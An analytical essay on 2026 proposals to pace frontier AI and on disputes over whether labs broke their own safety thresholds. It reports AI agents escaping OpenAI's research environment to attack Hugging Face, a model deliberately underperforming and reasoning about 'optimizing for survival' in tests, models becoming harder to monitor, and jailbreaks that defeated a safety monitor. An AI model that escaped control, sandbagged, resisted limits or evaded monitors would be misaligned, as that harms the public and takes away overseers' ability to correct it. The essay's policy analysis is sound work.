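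Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Investors therefore had no reason to expect the company to change its timeline. It did, but the prospectus wording leaves it free to reverse the change.

### The pacing letter and Amodei's first essay

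A company that stops alone may fall behind, so people who want a slower pace have looked for rules that would bind everyone. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

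The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were not asking for an immediate slowdown, which probably made the statement easier to sign. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 names, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Safe Superintelligence's Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI also backed the effort as a company, saying that AI might one day speed up model development so much that the world would need to pace that development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

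Anthropic called in June for a coordinated way to halt AI development. Such calls stem from concern that AI systems may soon build their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It warns that full self-improvement might make it easier for people to lose control of AI systems.

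In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to slow down now. He thinks the pause that some people wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Current models can do both, and he believes that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He considered the slowdown urgent because he feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

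Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government help, probably because rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted companies to start on voluntary standards without waiting for new laws.

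Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same the day the essay appeared. Any shared threshold depends heavily on this step, because without inspectors each company has to trust its rivals' claims that they have stopped. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

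### Waiting periods and blocking powers

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. In the wording Lifland quotes, the government could block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A well-defined procedure would limit arbitrary or secret decisions.

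The power over internal use is the important addition, because a law that covered only sales would not have applied to the July agents, which were confined to OpenAI's research programme until they broke out of it.

Amodei also proposed a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

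The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with its old AI tools, but only 60 with the new one. If it must wait W days before it uses the new one, the work takes

W + (120 − W) ÷ 2 = 60 + W ÷ 2

A 14-day wait adds one week of delay, and a wait of 60 to 90 days adds 30 to 45 days. If the new model made research only 10% faster, a 14-day wait would add just over one day. The rule therefore slows a company more when self-improvement is stronger, as a speed limit should. Research can continue during the wait because the old model can keep working.

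Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that the wait covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its internal model in many steps that are each too small to count as significant.

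The last of Amodei's principles is closest to a shared capability threshold. Governments would block a model that reached a certain level of ability if safety and security had not improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips, whereas deciding whether safety has improved enough means judging evidence that experts dispute. But a cap would slow harmless research, and better algorithms would let companies do more with the same chips.

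Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the tests and risk assessments would constrain companies. He thinks companies could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously unless someone with authority decides what a report must contain and whether it is good enough.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A shared limit needs a measure that works for every company. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better.

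Suppose a test text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these make 0.04. The perplexity is the cube root of 1 divided by that number:

∛(1 ÷ 0.04) = ∛25 ≈ 2.92

The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between about three equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the third token a probability of 0.2, the product is 0.08 and the perplexity falls to about 2.32. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here falls from 1.07 to 0.84.

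The published figures below are log-perplexities on OpenAI's main test set, its own internal code. The last column converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
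| The OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These differences look small but compound over a long text. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as probable. A model that predicts code that well must have learned a great deal about how programs work.

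OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, argues for using this number. The ordinary tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, while perplexity has stayed informative. Perplexity also applies regardless of how much of the research AI does. Anthropic has struggled to define a threshold for automated research because it has to work out how much of the progress came from AI, whereas inspectors using perplexity would only have to examine the resulting model. Developers can also track the score during pretraining and stop at an agreed level, before training the model to use tools.

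METR analysed OpenAI's figures in November and found that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

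That long flat stretch is also the best argument against relying on perplexity. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step, which made them far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants to use other measurements alongside perplexity, but adding them would bring back many of the difficulties that using a single number was meant to avoid.

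It is also hard to compare scores between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200. One splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

200 ÷ 250 = 0.8 and 200 ÷ 200 = 1.0

The two equally good models seem further apart than GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's new model. Dividing by bytes instead gives both equally good models 0.2. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested such a measure, bits per byte. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

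Few other companies have that data, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's score. Publishing the test would let them, but companies could then train on it, deliberately or by accident. A limit would also give a company close to it a reason to want a worse score, which it could get by training on less code without making its model much less dangerous in other fields. Inspectors would need access to each company's models and a secret test covering several kinds of text, which is another reason embedded evaluators matter.

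Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. If the floor is 0.60, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same change removes about a sixth. Regulators could therefore space their limits evenly and still see a much bigger jump in ability at one step than at the last.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. This matters less to regulators setting a safety limit than to customers, since an unreliable model can still be dangerous. The more serious problem is that regulators can't tell from a score which abilities to expect. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what will emerge at 0.68 to 0.70. A perplexity limit therefore can't replace tests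 for biological or cyber uplift. It would work best as a warning that a model may have abilities nobody has thought to test for.

Two METR employees were cautiously positive about perplexity. Ajeya Cotra called it a natural number to track and set limits around. The other, who writes as Tenobrus, wasn't sure it was exactly right but preferred it to computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its own scores, or to name a concrete alternative if it prefers capability tests. Anthropic may have to wait, because the law limits what companies can disclose just after selling shares to the public, and its restrictions last until December 14.

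### Monitorability as the first test

OpenAI's November 30 statement expresses perplexity and sets out two principles. The first is that people should limit how much smarter AI becomes than they are, even if it is perfectly aligned, because they may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The thresholds for biology and hacking include no such limit, and always allow a company to continue if its safeguards are good enough.

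Under the second principle, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people and automated monitors can tell what a model is doing, because it says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki expects this to continue at 0.68 to 0.70, with models more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated.

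Putting monitoring first makes sense because most other evidence about a model's tendencies depends on it. A developer that can still see what the model is doing may notice when its other safeguards fail. The main method at present is monitoring the model's written reasoning, and Pachocki cites inventing a successor to it as one example of a milestone that could allow companies to go past the first limit.

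OpenAI has not said how much monitorability would be enough. Researchers could hide known misbehaviour among ordinary tasks and measure how much of it the monitors catch, but a monitor that does well on planted examples may still miss misbehaviour its designers did not anticipate. Pachocki also has not set a first limit or a date. Companies have already released models at about 0.8, so a limit at 0.70 would leave them some room, while one at 0.76 would apply to work that OpenAI has already done.

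### What governments have begun

In the United States, companies have agreed to set safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed Amodei's first essay. Amodei writes that the accord also advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Altman sees the accord as a place to discuss perplexity, so it could become the forum where companies negotiate a first limit. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reporting incidents to each other would give the two governments less reason to assume the worst when something goes wrong, though a hotline can't slow AI development.

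Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban avoids having to decide when safeguards are good enough, but someone would still have to decide which models are too powerful, ideally before a company built them.

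On the day OpenAI and Amodei published their proposals, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The talks would include China, which is a G20 member and the country American officials most often cite as the reason not to slow down.

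## The argument over whether crossed thresholds should have stopped development

One objection to proposals for shared limits is that AI developers already had limits and went past them. Developers named abilities that would be too dangerous without further precautions, and development continued after their models acquired some of those abilities. Critics conclude that the thresholds meant nothing. That conclusion holds only if the policies committed developers to stopping, the models really reached the thresholds, and the developers failed to do what they had committed to.

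### The lines that critics count

Critics who argue that development should have stopped often list thresholds they say have been crossed. These lists commonly include chemical weapons, unsupervised action on the internet and autonomous replication, but these examples differ in status.

Several companies promise to monitor whether their models could help with chemical weapons, but critics complain that they mostly test for biological ones. OpenAI, for example, prioritises biological evaluations because biological weapons could do more harm, and uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. A model could therefore cross the chemical threshold without any test revealing it. Sceptics answer that a mass-casualty chemical attack takes industrial quantities, controlled ingredients and experience handling corrosive materials, which a chatbot can't supply. Others reply that a small group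 could afford the equipment and that a model could help the group make the ingredients. Nobody seems to have published a trial that would settle the disagreement.

Many people who wrote about AI risk once thought that developers should not let models act freely online. Companies now sell this as a feature. OpenAI first ran the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, without internet access. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI later let users decide which sites an agent could reach because users said they understood the risks and wanted the flexibility. None of the leading frameworks made internet access a threshold, so no company broke a promise by allowing it.

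Anthropic named autonomous replication in its first policy, then reduced it to a checkpoint. Arguments over whether models can already replicate autonomously tend to become arguments over definitions, such as whether a model qualifies if a tester told it to copy itself.

One reply to these inventories is that a red line should describe what a developer must not do, such as release a model that fails a specified test, rather than what a model can do, because abilities improve in small steps and people rarely all agree on when a model has crossed a line. Critics also disagree about whether to draw more lines. Some think each line a company crosses without consequences makes the next one easier to ignore. Others point out that people break laws too, and that the remedy is enforcement.

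### What the policies promised

Most thresholds promised safeguards and not a stop, so a company that reached one could carry on once it had the required protections.

| Model | Rule at the threshold | Had the model crossed it? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Add ASL-3 protections | Anthropic could not rule it out | Added them and released the model |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Do not deploy | Yes | Released the model |
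| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Add security, safeguards against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI could not rule it out | Added the first two and disputed the third |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI could not rule it out, then confirmed it | Paused work that fell short of new rules, then released the model |
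| Anthropic's expected models, November 2026 | More security, logging, testing and outside review | Yes, on Anthropic's forecast | Chose to delay its next model |

Only the Grok case fits the simplest form of the charge. In August 2025, xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1. The model had lied 71.9% of the time, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model works as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit.

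xAI's breach was easy to see because the threshold was a number, which is a good argument for numerical thresholds. But a company can also aim to score just under the threshold, and a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly more trustworthy than one that lies 51% of the time.

### Crossed, or not ruled out

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking without being sure that the model had the ability. It was the first model to pass all three of the company's hacking tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. In a simulated network attack test, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for its predecessor. Yet it solved none of the long attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. Critics who count this rating as a crossed threshold are using OpenAI's caution as evidence against it. If every precautionary rating were treated this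 way, companies would have a reason to wait for proof before giving a model a High rating.

The attack on Hugging Face in July provided strong evidence for a higher rating, but no new rating followed. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune that one of the models looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria, which would have required OpenAI to halt its development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the criteria but saw room for dispute. One criterion requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind, such as one that takes over the core of an operating system.

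Johnston's doubt does not apply to OpenAI's alternative criterion, a new attack strategy against a hardened target. It is unclear whether Hugging Face was hardened and whether the strategy was new. In practice, developers decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating but promised a technical report. It first rated a model Critical in September, and that model, Astra, had not taken part in the attack.

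A developer can also delay the decision by treating an updated product as an old model. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google should run new evaluations when performance rises materially. Gallagher recounts that a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, people used the new model for a week while nobody outside Google had seen its evaluations.

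### How good the safeguards were

To guard against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up a two-stage monitor to check prompts and answers, and required people who often used its advanced hacking features to verify their identity.

Testers found weaknesses in the monitor. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, using earlier models, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, and it worked on 78% of the harmful requests in a test set, with up to 200 tries at each. In a set of deliberately hard examples, the monitor caught 78% of the dangerous user prompts, and only 37% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous.

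OpenAI decided that these results need not delay the release. Someone who found a jailbreak would still face account monitoring and a possible ban, and the company expected to fix jailbreaks as they became public. This argument is reasonable for a model that might not have reached the High threshold. But OpenAI's standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI gives no figure for how much reduction is sufficient.

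### The Midas Project's complaint

The larger dispute was about safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reported on February 10, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these misalignment safeguards, which its framework required. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law.

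OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High for hacking, with no other condition. OpenAI replied that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long operations without human direction. It gave this reading in the system card published with the model, where it called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version.

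OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. When OpenAI describes the risk that these safeguards address, it refers to models that could get past its technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the safeguards exist to prevent that harm, a model that can't work alone for long may not need them.

But OpenAI's separate entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model is rated High or Critical in any category, so on OpenAI's reading, the requirement in the hacking entry would add almost nothing. This gives the Midas Project the better argument about the wording. Calvin also found the text unambiguous, and according to Gallagher, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz did too.

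Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this conclusion. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project added that the company's previous, weaker model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, yet assumed that it lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not properly measure.

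OpenAI had monitored its own staff's use of Codex for five months and believed, based on the records, that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring reviewed the model's actions after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal risks. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, also found little covert deception, but in its tests the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its knowledge and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release.

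Five months later, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking Hugging Face. They ran on newer models, so the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it does show why the requirement existed. Speaking to Fortune, Johnston asked where the safeguards were, now that a model rated High for hacking clearly had the autonomy that OpenAI's reading required.

No official finding on the complaint seems to have followed. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

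California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It does not appear to depend on SB 53 or the February complaint. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

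IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that, according to the state, OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

The total could be far larger if the court counted misled users instead. Either way, the other remedies probably matter more. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By mid-November no court had ruled on any of this.

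The suit could still affect voluntary thresholds. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and if a court agrees, a company could be liable for a public promise that no AI law required it to make. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or making fewer.

### Did the thresholds work?

Developers' best defense is that the thresholds triggered safeguards. The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex led OpenAI to add the monitor and the identity checks, even though it doubted that the model had reached that level, and the Critical clause delayed some work on Astra. It is harder to show that the thresholds caused the caution, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public without having a cyber threshold. The defense is also weaker for internal use, where OpenAI's misalignment safeguards were missing or inadequate in both February and July.

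Other critics accept that the thresholds had some effect but say that companies later loosened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

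The finding is expert opinion, not a count of broken promises. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3 on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside specialists graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Each criticism of the pause promises in the detailed findings comes from a single reviewer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

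The finding also covers changes of very different sizes. Anthropic replaced its main promise, while OpenAI added an exception but kept its duty to halt at Critical, which it acted on two months after the index's cut-off date. Anthropic's framework still got the best grade, a B-, because the reviewers found it the most detailed. Companies that promise less have less to retreat from, so a list of retreats can make the more ambitious companies look worst.

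Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised policies let a company go ahead in some circumstances without a strong argument that a system is safe, which is different from going ahead when the system has been shown to be unsafe. Axios reported a reply from only one company, Mistral, which objected that the index penalises open models, a complaint unrelated to pauses.

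### Could a voluntary threshold ever bind?

Gallagher thinks voluntary thresholds fail because of the incentives around them, not because the people involved are negligent. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety will drop such promises once they become inconvenient.

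Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements because of it. If he is right about the pressure, a stricter promise could lead a company to test its models less honestly, unless someone outside the company runs the tests.

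Newman and colleagues want outsiders to help set the thresholds, but would not count most industry bodies as outsiders, because the leading developers provide nearly all of those bodies' funding. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended laws that leave the details to companies, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the regulated companies should either.

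Governments can stop a release quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Anthropic had not decided that Fable crossed a threshold that required suspension. But developers can't plan safeguards around a rule that isn't published in advance.

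OpenAI's Critical clause delayed some work, so voluntary thresholds can slow development. But OpenAI decided for itself when the clause applied and what it required.

### Were the dangers overstated?

If the dangers named in the policies were exaggerated, developers may have been right to continue development, and their mistake was setting the thresholds too low. People who hold this view can cite the weak results of laboratory trials with novices and the absence of any known mass-casualty attack that depended on AI.

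The second point is weaker than it sounds. Suppose one person thinks that today's models create a 5% chance of such an attack each year, and another puts it at 0.5%. A quiet year has a 95% chance of happening if the first person is right and a 99.5% chance if the second is. Someone who began by thinking both views equally likely should afterwards give the second a probability of

0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

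So one quiet year hardly distinguishes between them. Safeguards may also have helped keep the year quiet, in which case removing them because nothing happened would be a mistake. This view is harder to hold about hacking and loss of control after the Hugging Face attack, though that attack killed nobody.

### How to tell a revision from an evasion

Developers have to be able to change their thresholds, because they wrote many of them before they knew much about the models. A change that makes a threshold less strict is not necessarily an evasion. Four things can help show whether it is: when the company made the change, whether it had given its reasons beforehand, whether anyone outside the company reviewed the change, and whether the new rule could ever stop a release.

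The timing of a policy change is hard to interpret because developers release models so often that most dates are close to a launch. Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks, and critics suspect any change made within two weeks either side of a release. That covers 28 of every 42 days, so two thirds of changes made at random would look suspicious. It is more useful to ask whether the change altered the outcome for a particular model.

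OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework does fairly well on these tests, although it included the exception for reckless rivals and dropped persuasion. If OpenAI was right that none of its models could yet pose severe risks, the changes to the biology and hacking rules did not exempt any model that the old rules would have restricted. The timing was not ideal, since o3, which did very well on virology questions, came out the same month. OpenAI published the criteria it used to decide which dangers to track, so critics could check the removal of persuasion against them and disagree. It also consulted outside experts, but nothing indicates that any of them could reject the changes.

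Within three months of rewriting its rules, OpenAI had to apply the new High biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, and after sixteen months the Critical clause restricted its work on Astra. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a company trying to escape its own rules would have been unlikely to write ones that restricted its products so soon.

OpenAI's February 2026 reinterpretation of the misalignment requirement does much worse. OpenAI published it on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The new reading changed the outcome for that model, because OpenAI's internal monitoring would not have satisfied the plain wording. OpenAI said it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, so the public had no earlier statement to compare with the new reading. No outside body reviewed the change before the release. The narrower requirement could still restrict a model with long-range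 autonomy, but OpenAI had no robust test for that ability and had not said what result would trigger the requirement.

OpenAI may have sincerely believed that it had meant this all along. Even so, a company that discovers an ambiguity just as a model is ready can apply the stricter reading to that model and change the rule for the next one. This would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, but outsiders would not have had to rely on its account of what it meant.
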